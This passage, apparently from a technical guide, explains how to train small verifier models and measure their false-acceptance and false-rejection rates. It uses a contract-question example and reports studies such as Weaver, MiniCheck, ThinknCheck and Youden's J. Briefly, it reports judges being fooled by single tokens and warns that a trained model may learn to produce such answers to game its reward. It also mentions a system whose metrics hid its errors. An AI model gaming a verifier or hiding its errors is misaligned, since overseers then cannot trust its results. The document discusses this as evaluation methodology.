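The human labels in step 3 are the only part of ThinkPRM's training that doesn't come from a model, so the case for distillation depends heavily on how much the verifier needs them. If a small verifier could learn just as well from unfiltered critiques, the company would hardly need its lawyers; otherwise, distillation saves less than it appears to.

*Process Reward Models That Think* calls the filter crucial, based on an experiment that compared two filters. The first required every step label to match the human label. The second required only that the critique's last verdict agree with the correctness of the final answer. It let through 128,000 critiques, almost twice as many as the 65,000 from the stricter filter, yet the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on them was clearly worse. This is good evidence that detailed ground truth is better than coarse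 ground truth, but the experiment had no unfiltered version, so it doesn't show how much worse a verifier would be with no ground truth at all.

If both filters drew on the same pool of critiques, the two totals imply that roughly half of the critiques that reached the right final verdict contained an error before that point. A company that checks only the teacher's final verdicts would train on many such critiques, including ones where the teacher rejects "thirty days" because it misread clause 12 and missed the amendment. Even the strict filter compares only labels, so a critique that gives a bad reason for a correct label can still pass. The researchers acknowledge that some such critiques may remain.

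The figure of 8,100 labels also understates the human marking required, because it counts only the critiques the researchers kept, and they needed human labels to reject the others too. For the contract company, the equivalent would be a lawyer marking a thousand or more answers step by step, which is expensive but costs far less than writing the critiques by hand.

Rao and colleagues used a coarser filter. Their verifier reads a document and decides whether it supports a claim, a task much closer to the contract case. GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning and a verdict for 30,400 examples that people had already labelled. They dropped every example on which GPT-4o-mini's verdict differed from the label, about 21%, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the remaining 24,100. They also read a sample of 100 reasoning traces and found them accurate.

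Unless the label is wrong, the examples this kind of filter discards are the ones the teacher got wrong, and they are probably harder than average. The filter keeps the student from learning the teacher's mistakes, but it doesn't supply correct critiques to replace them, so the student gets less practice on these cases. If the teacher regularly overlooks amendments, filtering will remove most of the contracts in which an amendment matters. A lawyer could write critiques for a few of the discarded examples, which would probably be a better use of the lawyer's time than marking more easy ones.

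Benchmark labels are sometimes wrong. *SAFE* (2026) describes screening a benchmark before using it to train a verifier, because in some examples the passages meant to contain the evidence lacked part of it. A verifier trained on such examples would learn to accept claims that the text doesn't support. Rao and colleagues did not investigate why GPT-4o-mini and the labels disagreed, so GPT-4o-mini may have been right in some of their missing 21%.

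The verifier ThinknCheck reached a *balanced accuracy* of 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims and documents with human labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. Subtracting it from 100% gives the average of the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, which is 21.9% for ThinknCheck.

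The same model trained to give only a verdict, with no reasoning, scored 57.5. This does not establish Rao and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning is essential. The previous system they compare against, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 77.4 without writing any reasoning. An earlier version of that system, with only 770 million parameters, scored 74.7 on an earlier form of the benchmark, also without reasoning. A small model can evidently learn this task from verdicts alone, so the score of 57.5 may have more to do with how this particular model was trained than with the lack of reasoning. ThinknCheck also had the advantage of training on examples from the same sources as the test, while the previous system trained on synthetic data.

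In the same study, the best verdicts came with critiques of medium length. The verifier tended to accept too readily when critiques were very short and to reject too readily when they were very long. But harder examples also produce longer critiques, so shortening the critiques might not improve the verdicts.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct verdicts instead of having it copy a teacher. This scored only 52.6 when starting from the untrained model, and lowered the distilled model's score to 74.2. The model had drifted towards accepting any claim that reused the document's wording. On the contract question, it would wrongly accept "thirty days" because the phrase is copied from clause 12.

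### Distilling scores without reasons

In a system called Weaver, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter classifier to reproduce the combined score of up to 33 existing verifiers, without distilling any reasoning. Weaver relies much less on ground truth than ThinkPRM does. It needed labels for only about 1% of the data, which came to five or ten questions with their answers.

Weaver has to work out which of its verifiers to trust without knowing which answers are correct, and it does this by looking at how often they agree. Suppose a share *r* of the answers is correct. Verifier *i* accepts a share *a*<sub>*i*</sub> of the correct answers and a share *b*<sub>*i*</sub> of the wrong ones, which is its false-acceptance rate. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent, then for any two of them:

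*share that both accept* = *r* *a*<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*j*</sub> + (1 − *r*) *b*<sub>*i*</sub> *b*<sub>*j*</sub>

Counting the left-hand side requires no ground truth, and the few labelled questions give an estimate of *r*. The 33 verifiers form 528 pairs, which give 528 such equations with only 66 unknown rates. Weaver finds the rates that fit best and uses them to combine the verifiers' verdicts on each answer into one probability that the answer is correct.

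Agreement between verifiers can indicate their accuracy. Two verifiers might each accept 60% of a set of answers in which half are correct. If they guess independently, they will both accept 36% of the answers. If each instead accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, they will both accept 40% of the set. Weaver treats that extra agreement as a sign of accuracy. But two verifiers that make the same mistakes also agree more often than chance, and Weaver's formula cannot distinguish shared mistakes from accuracy.

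Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Weaver's full set of verifiers chose a correct answer 73.2% of the time, and the distilled classifier did so 71.8% of the time.

The classifier needed to train on 80% of the data from the same benchmark to do so well. With only 5%, its accuracy fell to 42.6%, slightly below the 42.9% achieved by taking Llama's first answer. For a set of 500 mathematics problems, 80% of the data would be up to 40,000 scored answers. No person has to label them, but the large verifiers have to score every one. ThinkPRM used far fewer examples, about a thousand, but each came with written reasons and human labels.

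The published figures for how much compute distillation saves are inconsistent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that running Weaver on 100 answers to one question takes 35.35 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations), and that the distilled version takes 1.01. That is a saving of 97.1%, or a factor of 35, but they describe it as 99.97% and as a factor of more than 1,000, and the caption of one graph gives 97.3%.

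The 1.01 exaFLOPs probably include the computation Llama used to write the answers. Adding the distilled verifier reportedly takes only 0.57% more computation than writing the answers alone. If so, writing took about 1.00 exaFLOPs and checking less than 0.006. The verifier is also 0.57% of Llama's size, which fits this reading. The computation for checking alone then fell by about 99.98%, close to the claimed 99.97%, while the computation for the whole process, which would determine the bill, fell by about 97%.

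### Invented errors

*MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to construct training examples before researchers were distilling critiques into small verifiers for documents. One of its two methods starts from a human-written claim. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all these sentences, which supports the claim, and other documents that each omit one sentence and so probably don't support it. GPT-4 also checks that the claim's support depended on the omitted sentence. The other method starts from real documents and removes sentences.

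These examples require a model to combine information from different places, as the contract question does. The contract supports "sixty days" with the amendment and "thirty days" without it. A verifier that looks only for matching words in clause 12 will get one of the two wrong.

The best version of MiniCheck was a classifier with 770 million parameters, trained with cross-entropy on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an older dataset. Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 74.7, compared with 75.3 for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 claims in the test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. The choice of examples mattered more than their number, since the same base model scored only 61.4 after training on 163,000 examples from the older dataset alone.

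GPT-4 is no longer a demanding comparison, and later work found weaknesses that the average score didn't show. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that a small fine-tuned verifier did far worse than larger models, especially on claims that take several steps of reasoning to check. Adding 25,200 synthetic examples of such claims to the training data improved a small verifier considerably, which suggests that part of the problem was too few examples of this kind.

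Rao and colleagues tested the later MiniCheck model, which has 7 billion parameters, on scientific claims. Its balanced accuracy was 50.0, no better than guessing, while ThinknCheck's was 64.7. Like other classifiers, MiniCheck gives no reasons, but a lawyer could narrow down where an error is by splitting the answer into separate claims and checking each one.

### What small verifiers fail to learn

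Arithmetic is the clearest weakness. Rao and colleagues turned grade-school mathematics problems into short documents with claims about the result, so that the verifier had to do the calculation to judge the claim. ThinknCheck got 52.2% right and MiniCheck 51.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding about 400 of these examples and 600 scientific ones to ThinknCheck's training raised its score to 61.0%, which is still poor for grade-school arithmetic.

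Kang and colleagues found the same weakness in models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters that checked their own solutions. The models learned to write critiques from GPT-4o-mini and to score steps from a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. The training helped, but they still missed calculation and factual errors. In a simpler test, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters checked additions of three-digit numbers, and its accuracy fell steadily as the sums got longer. Letting it write and run a short program removed most of this drop.

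They give a mathematical argument for why tools help. To check whether *a* + *b* = *c* for all numbers below *M*, a model without a tool has to store an amount of information that grows at least as fast as *M*<sup>3</sup>, because there are about 2*M*<sup>3</sup> combinations of the three numbers. A model that can call a calculator doesn't need to store any of them. But the argument treats every sum as a separate fact to memorise, and a model that had learned the ordinary rule for addition wouldn't need to memorise them all. The argument is therefore better as a description of how small models seem to behave than as evidence of a hard limit on what they can do.

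Their solution is to check answers in two steps. First, the small model writes code that repeats the calculations, and any answer that fails gets a score of zero. Then the distilled verifier scores the rest as usual. On competition mathematics, a critique writer with 1 billion parameters and the code check did better than one with 8 billion parameters and no code check. However, the code check made results worse in geometry and on the hardest problems. It can also only reject answers, so a correct answer that it rejects by mistake keeps its score of zero.

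For factual claims, they replaced the code with a search that retrieved three Wikipedia articles. This also helped, but less consistently, because some of the articles were irrelevant. The contract verifier has less use for such a search because it already has the text it needs. It would need code to calculate, for example, the last date on which a supplier can give notice, which requires counting days across months of different lengths.

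A tool can't fix a verifier that has learned to follow the steps of checking without exercising judgment. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) show this in *Procedure without Judgment*, though their small model explains decisions and doesn't verify answers. In their experiment, a set of rules allows or blocks a request from an AI agent, such as sending a file to an outside address. The small model has to name a set of facts that is enough to determine the decision and contains nothing unnecessary. It can't see the rules, but it can use an exact checker to test whether a given set of facts is enough.

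A simple algorithm always finds an explanation that is sufficient and contains nothing unnecessary. It starts with all the facts and tries removing each in turn, leaving out any that aren't needed. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of the algorithm at work. On new requests under the same rules, which involved ten facts, the model gave an exactly right explanation 92% of the time. On three other sets of rules, 94% of its explanations were sufficient, but only 48% contained nothing unnecessary. Claude Haiku 4.5, with no training on the task and only a one-sentence instruction to leave out unneeded facts, was exactly right on all 47 of the same cases. The small model had memorised a schedule of ten checks and made all ten even when there were only three facts to check.

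They also compared two teachers by training one student on 148 examples from the algorithm and another on 148 examples from Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The Claude examples were chosen because they ended in an exactly right explanation, so both students saw only correct work. In three training runs, the algorithm's student was ahead by 16, 47 and 61 points under the original rules, but the Claude models' student was ahead by 2 to 10 points under unfamiliar rules. Filtering for correct answers, as was done for ThinkPRM, evidently leaves much of what the student will learn undetermined.

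Further training against ground truth didn't solve the problem either. Arunkumar and colleagues continued training the student of the Claude models with a reward from the exact checker. The student's share of exactly right explanations rose from 53% to 56%, a difference well within what chance could produce, and in a second run, started from another copy of the student, it fell to 6%.

A contract verifier could fail in the same way. If every training critique discusses the main clause and then the amendments, the verifier may follow that order for every contract, even when the exception is in a schedule or a side letter. Its critiques would look thorough, and its verdicts would be good on contracts like the ones it trained on. The company should therefore keep at least one type of contract out of the training data and use it for testing.

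## Measuring how many errors the verifier misses

After training its verifier, the company still doesn't know how many of the checked model's wrong answers the verifier accepts. It can't tell from its everyday records, because an accepted error looks just like a correct answer there. (Rajput and colleagues built a system whose own metrics hid its errors.) The company needs to test the verifier on questions whose answers it knows.

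### Running the test

1. The company draws a random sample of the questions it expects to ask, leaving out any contracts used in training. The checked model answers them with the same instructions and documents it will have in use.
2. A lawyer marks each answer right or wrong without seeing the verifier's verdicts. The verifier never receives the correct answers.
3. The company fixes the verifier's instructions and the score at which it accepts an answer, using other data. It then runs the verifier once on every answer in the sample.
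4. It reports the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates separately, along with the number of outputs that contained no usable verdict.

Suppose the checked model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. The verifier accepts 40 of the wrong answers and rejects 45 of the 900 correct ones, so its false-acceptance rate is 40% and its false-rejection rate is 5%.

Mistakes in the labels can badly distort the first rate. To save the lawyer's time, the company could have a program compare each answer with a stored correct one, but such programs often reject correct answers written in an unfamiliar format. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025) found that, on one mathematics dataset, rule-based checkers accepted 84% of correct answers and language models accepted 92%. *TinyV* found that more than 38% of the answers an automatic checker rejected were correct.

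If a program marks 5% of the company's 900 correct answers as wrong, it adds 45 correct answers to the 100 that are wrong. The verifier rightly accepts about 43 of those 45, but each one counts as a false acceptance, so the measured false acceptance rate rises from 40% to 57%. The lawyer should therefore recheck every answer that the program marked wrong and the verifier accepted.

Wrong labels can make a verifier seem to miss more errors than it does. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of computer hardware designs. Each model received a specification and one piece of circuit code, and had to judge whether the code was correct. A simulator supplied the labels. In six of the original 120 pairs of correct and faulty code, the "faulty" version was logically correct and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of all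 the bugs the reviewers had seemed to miss. Most reviewers had also seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one code-writing model. After Mahmud removed the bad labels, nine of the 12 reviewers missed none of that model's bugs.

### Why the errors must be the checked model's own

Altering correct answers is faster than collecting 100 real wrong ones, but a verifier may miss fewer of the altered answers. For each of 42 circuit designs, Mahmud compared a real bug, written by a language model that was trying to produce working code, with an invented bug, made by changing a single operator. The 12 reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 judgments (5.6%) and the invented one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Each set of 504 judgments covers only 42 different bugs, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but ten of the 12 reviewers missed more real bugs than invented ones.

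Mahmud suggests that a changed operator is easy to spot, whereas a model's own bug is in code that the model wrote to look right. Similarly, in the contract case, an invented error such as "six hundred days" stands out, while the model's own error, "thirty days", comes with an accurate quotation from clause 12.

Real errors are also hard to think up in advance, so planted errors are likely to miss some of them. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, write that when systems answer questions from a database, the language model rarely makes up a number and more often chooses the wrong column or definition while doing everything else properly. In their illustration, a query counts the sites in one state and returns 2 instead of 213 because the organisation had stopped filling in the location column years earlier.

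Training on planted errors has a similar weakness. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Gemma and Llama models learned to correct planted errors but did more than 40 percentage points worse on errors they had made themselves. The experiments used simple tasks and tested self-correction, so they are only indirect evidence about verifiers.

Testing a verifier on real errors from a different model can mislead just as much. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B check mathematics solutions from several models. It rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't due to the models being tested on different problems. A company that tested this verifier on the weaker model's errors and then used it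 on the stronger model would expect to miss about a third of the errors but would miss more than four-fifths.

### How many labels the test needs

The precision of the false-acceptance rate depends on the number of wrong answers in the sample, not on the total number of answers. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

*margin* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the measured false-acceptance rate and *n* is the number of wrong answers. With a rate of 0.40 and 100 wrong answers, the margin is 0.096, so the true rate is probably between about 30% and 50%. That is precise enough to show that the verifier misses many errors, but not to distinguish it from a verifier that misses 45%.

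The lawyer can't tell in advance which answers are wrong, so testing the verifier on a more accurate model requires more labelled predictions. If the model gets 10% of questions wrong, finding 100 wrong answers takes about 1,000 labelled predictions. If it gets 3% wrong, it takes about 3,300. Halving the margin of error from ten points to five takes about four times as many, or roughly 4,000 and 13,300.

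Measuring the false-rejection rate takes almost no extra work. The 1,000 predictions include 900 correct answers, enough to estimate a rate of 5% with a margin of error of 1.4 points. Labelling only the answers that the verifier rejects would save money, but the company would then never see a false acceptance.

The approximation fails when the verifier misses very few errors. In the hardware test, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of the 114 bugs, so the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The exact method that Mahmud used for such intervals gives an upper limit of about 3.2% on the miss rate, so the model could still miss about one error in 31.

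All these figures assume independent observations. Running the verifier ten times on each of 100 wrong answers still gives a sample of 100 wrong answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that counting several verdicts on one item as separate evidence overstates certainty. Ten questions about the same contract also give the company less information than ten questions about different contracts, because one overlooked amendment could cause errors in all ten answers.

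### Why accuracy misleads, and Youden's J

In the contract example, the verifier rejects 60 wrong answers and accepts 855 correct ones, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. A verifier that accepted every answer would catch no errors, yet its accuracy would be only 1.5 percentage points lower, at 90%.

Accuracy can favour the worse verifier. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 83 broke a safety policy. Judge A missed 20 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. Judge B missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B had the higher accuracy, 89.5% compared with 84.7%. A judge that flagged nothing would have had a higher accuracy than either, 91.7%.

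They recommend a measure that doctors have long used for diagnostic tests, called Youden's *J*:

*J* = 1 − *false-acceptance rate* − *false-rejection rate*

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1. One that accepts everything has a *J* of 0 because its false-acceptance rate is 100%, and so does one that rejects everything, because its false-rejection rate is 100%. A verifier that rejects a random fifth of the answers also has a *J* of 0 (1 − 0.8 − 0.2). A verifier can raise *J* only by treating right and wrong answers differently. The proportion of wrong answers in the sample doesn't affect *J*.

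The contract verifier has a *J* of 0.55. Judge A scores 0.61 and Judge B 0.49, although Judge B has the higher accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which Rao and colleagues used for ThinknCheck, equals (1 + *J*) ÷ 2, so it carries the same information. ThinknCheck's balanced accuracy of 78.1% corresponds to a *J* of 0.56.

A weakness of *J* is that it gives the two rates equal weight. Judge A caught 16 more violations than Judge B but also raised 64 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes an expensive hour to resolve and each violation does little harm, Judge B may be the better choice. The two rates should therefore always appear alongside *J*.

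*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) shows what can go wrong when people look only at the errors a verifier catches. In the study, an AI agent plans actions such as refunds and order changes, and a language model reviews the plan before the agent carries it out. The researchers built pairs of plans that differed in one action, correct in one plan and a planted error in the other. The reviewer read between one and eight actions at a time.

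As the number of actions rose from one to eight, the share of errors in retail plans that Llama 3.3 70B caught rose from about 77% to 97%, but the share of correct plans it rejected also rose, from 42% to 94%. Its *J* peaked at 0.60 with two actions and fell to 0.04 with eight. The model was rejecting many more plans without getting better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. All six models in the study did best with one or two actions, both in retail and in a second set of tasks, writing programs to operate apps.

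The retail figures are rough because there were only 31 correct plans. The second set had 200 correct plans, and Llama's *J* fell less steeply there, from 0.50 to 0.19. The errors were also invented, so the share caught is probably higher than it would be for real errors.

The reviewer lacked information it needed, because later actions in a plan often depended on the results of earlier actions that hadn't been carried out yet. When Han and colleagues supplied recorded results for those earlier actions, *J* for eight retail actions recovered to 0.49. The drop therefore doesn't mean that long documents confuse verifiers. A contract verifier might behave the same way if a search tool gave it too few passages. It would reject whatever it couldn't confirm, which would make its false-acceptance rate misleadingly low.

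### How widely measured rates vary

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic verifiers that supply rewards in language model training. Most of these verifiers have a reference answer to compare with, but their error rates vary greatly.

The table gives some of them, with *J* calculated from the two rates. Gupta and Joshi take the MATH-500 figures, which cover a set of competition problems, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The figures for GSM8K and APPS, a set of programming problems, come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025). The hardware figures are Mahmud's.

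| Verifier | Task | False acceptance | False rejection | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | Hardware code | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking | Hardware code | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.96 |

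El Mansouri and colleagues measured AceMath-7B-RM's 2.0% false-acceptance rate on wrong answers they made by changing numbers in correct ones, so the rate for a model's real mistakes could be much higher. They invented errors to get equal numbers of right and wrong answers. AceMath produces a continuous score, which they converted to "accept" or "reject" using a threshold. Its low false-acceptance rate and high false-rejection rate partly reflect where they set that threshold.

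GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 both miss very few bugs. GPT-4.1 misses slightly fewer, so a company that measured only false acceptance would slightly prefer it, even though it rejects more than half of all correct code.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that language-model verifiers tend to accept too much, with AceMath as an exception. The hardware reviewers erred in the opposite direction, together rejecting correct code 325 times and missing a bug 59 times on equal numbers of correct and faulty modules. So a company can't predict which way its own verifier will err just because it is a language model.

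Invented answers can also make a verifier look worse than it is. Gupta and Joshi cite *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Zhao and colleagues, who submitted stock openings and single symbols, such as a colon, in place of solutions. Llama 3 70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. This matters a great deal to a developer who rewards a model during training for answers the verifier accepts, because the model may learn to produce such answers. A frozen model that answers contract questions has no such training and will rarely produce them.

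### When to measure again

The false-acceptance rate is specific to a verifier and the model it checks, so the company has to measure the rate again if it replaces that model or the developer updates it behind the API. The results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rate will usually be higher for a stronger model. The new model will probably also make fewer mistakes, so collecting 100 of them will take more labels than before.

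Watching how many answers the verifier rejects is cheaper, but it can't replace the test. The share it rejects is:

*share rejected* = (1 − *false-acceptance rate*) × *e* + *false-rejection rate* × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the share of the checked model's answers that are wrong. In the contract example this comes to 10.5%. Suppose it drops to 6.5% after an update. The checked model may have improved, so that only about 2.7% of its answers are wrong instead of 10%. Or it may be wrong as often as before, with the verifier now accepting 80% of its errors instead of 40%. The two explanations produce the same rejection count, and only new labels can tell them apart.

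A change in the questions can affect the false-rejection rate even more. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers in the study by Zhou and colleagues rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. A verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so on hard problems it may reject a correct answer because its own is wrong. If the company moves from supply contracts to complicated leases, it should measure both rates on leases and report them separately from the rates on supply contracts, so that good results on many easy questions don't obscure poor results on hard ones.

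Changing the verifier's instructions can also affect its accuracy. When Mahmud asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before giving its verdict, rather than explain the verdict afterwards, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected correct code less often.

Repeating the test after a change of model can take less work than the first test. The correct notice period in an old contract is still sixty days, so the lawyer only has to compare the new model's answers with the stored correct ones. For new questions, the lawyer has to read the contracts from the beginning to find the correct answers.

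## Acting on a verdict and counting the cost

At the rates invented for its test, the contract verifier accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. If 1,000 of the checked model's 10,000 answers are wrong, the verifier accepts 400 of them, along with 8,550 of the 9,000 correct ones. The error rate falls from 10% across all the answers to about 4.5% (400 ÷ 8,950) among the accepted ones. The verifier rejects the other 1,050 answers, of which 600 (57%) are wrong.

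Now suppose the company switches to a better model that gets only 300 questions wrong. Its errors are harder to spot, so the verifier accepts 55% of them. The error rate falls from 3% among all answers to about 1.8% among the accepted ones (165 ÷ 9,380). The verifier flags 620 answers for a lawyer to review, but only 135 of them (22%) are wrong.

This drop is mostly because errors are rarer, not because the verifier is worse at finding them. If the verifier had still accepted only 40% of the errors, 27% of its flags would have been right. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, describes the same problem and concludes that checking with language models is worthwhile only where errors are common or a person filters out the false alarms.

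### Verifier gain

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues measure the improvement with a quantity they call verifier gain:

*verifier gain* = *precision* − *accuracy*

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and accuracy is the share of all the checked model's answers that are correct. The gain, precision minus accuracy, is 5.5 percentage points for the company's first model (95.5 − 90) and 1.2 points for the better one (98.2 − 97).

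Precision depends on the checked model's accuracy *p*, the false-acceptance rate *f* and the false-rejection rate *r*:

*precision* = *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The part in square brackets is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. Subtracting *p* and simplifying gives:

*verifier gain* = *p*(1 − *p*) × *J* ÷ *share accepted*

*J* is Youden's *J*, or 1 − *f* − *r*. For the first model, the gain is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.55 ÷ 0.895, which is 0.055. A verifier helps only if its *J* is above zero. Even if the verifier stays as good as before, the gain shrinks as the checked model improves, because *p*(1 − *p*) approaches zero as *p* approaches 1.

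Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that a verifier's accuracy poorly predicted its usefulness. Models that solved more problems were usually more accurate verifiers, but they gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker models did. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as giving it.

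### Withholding an answer

The company can use verdicts in three ways. It can withhold rejected answers, ask the checked model to try again, or escalate.

The simplest option is to withhold the rejected answers. The company releases the 8,950 accepted answers and leaves 1,050 questions unanswered, which removes 600 wrong answers and 450 correct ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than three-quarters as much harm as a correct answer does good. With the better model, withholding removes 135 wrong answers and 485 correct ones, so a wrong answer would have to do more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good for withholding to be worthwhile.

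Withholding answers can't help if only the number of correct answers matters. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses published results from an AI agent that repairs faults in real software. With one attempt per fault, the agent fixed 32.5% of them. When a verifier filtered the repairs, the share fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt.

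A verifier may decide better which answers to withhold if it can ask questions first. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a method called prover-verifier deliberation. The checked model gives its answer with three to five supporting claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the most doubtful claim, and the checked model then defends the claim or changes its answer. The system releases an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the model never changed it. On the contract question, asking "Does anything later in the file change clause 12?" might lead the model to find the amendment.

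In a test on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 verified its answers. The system released 77% of the answers, and 84.2% of these were correct, compared with 52.2% of the withheld ones. This took about three model calls per question. When the verifier had to make at least one challenge, the system released 65% of the answers and 89.9% of them were correct, but it needed about six calls per question.

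A simpler method, which asks Sonnet each question eight times and releases only unanimous answers, did better. It released 72% of answers, and 91.5% of those were correct. The two methods miss partly different errors. Only 54% of answers passed both, but 96.3% of those were correct.

Deliberation failed with the same two models on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions. Only 15.2% of the released answers were correct, compared with 22.3% of the withheld ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't judge. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro verifying, 59.0% of the released answers were correct, compared with 31.0% of the withheld ones.

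The failure shows up only as a difference in accuracy between released and withheld answers. Calculating that difference requires knowing the correct answers, so detecting the failure requires ground truth, even though it has been described as a warning sign that doesn't.

### Trying again

The company could ask the checked model again after each rejection until the verifier accepts an answer. Iyengar gives a formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer within *N* attempts:

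*chance of success* = *precision* × [1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>]

Here *s* is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. For the company's first model, the chance is 85.5% with one attempt, 94.5% with two and 95.4% with three. It can never exceed the precision, 95.5%, because more attempts make the verifier more likely to accept an answer but don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

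Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew attention to this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write short programs, used a standard set of tests as the verifier, and used a much larger set as the ground truth. For some weaker models, so many of the programs that passed the standard tests were wrong that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

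They also worked out how many attempts to allow if wrong programs do harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. These results cover only programming, and the harm from accepting wrong programs grew much more slowly with the number of attempts for some models than for others.

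More attempts can do harm because questions differ in difficulty. The model soon gets the easy questions right, and the verifier accepts those answers. The questions left for later attempts are mostly hard, and an accepted answer to a hard question is more likely to be wrong.

The formula doesn't account for this because it treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose the company's model gets the same 1,000 questions wrong on every try because it overlooks amendments. Trying again can't produce a correct answer to any of them, but it gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong one. If the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer to each of the 1,000, the error rate returns to 10%. The company would then have been better off withholding the answers after the first rejection.

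Real models come close to this. On average, Llama 3 8B solved problems in a mathematics benchmark on 27% of its attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar found that the actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

A stronger model's errors can get past the verifier more often yet make up a smaller share of the accepted answers, as in the contract example. Two results that seem to conflict can therefore both be true. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false acceptances, measured as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Iyengar measured the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and found that on similar programming tests it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

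Using the verifier during the search for an answer doesn't remove the limit. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* tested systems in which a verifier decides which partial solutions to continue. These systems beat plain repeated sampling with few samples but fell behind it with many, because the verifiers misranked some solutions.

Giving the hardest questions the most attempts also doesn't help much. If a model solves a question with probability *p* on each try, the chance that attempt number *k* + 1 is the first to succeed is *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. This is close to zero for questions that the model almost never solves, so when attempts are limited, it is better to use them on other questions. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) used a related model's past results to predict which questions were solvable. On the hardest set of problems, this raised the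 share solved from 14% to 27% with the same number of attempts.

That gain persisted with a verifier that rejected 20% of correct answers, but it almost disappeared with one that accepted 5% of wrong answers. Even a low false-acceptance rate is very harmful on hard problems. If a model is right only 2% of the time, a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones will accept about five wrong answers for every two correct ones.

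How strict the verifier should be also depends on the number of attempts. The best plan Iyengar found for the software agent used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient verifier with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

### Escalating the uncertain answers

The company can also send doubtful answers to a lawyer. Kiyani and colleagues show that if a verifier's scores are the true probabilities that answers are correct, the best policy is to accept answers that score above one threshold, reject those that score below a second, lower threshold, and send the rest to a stronger check.

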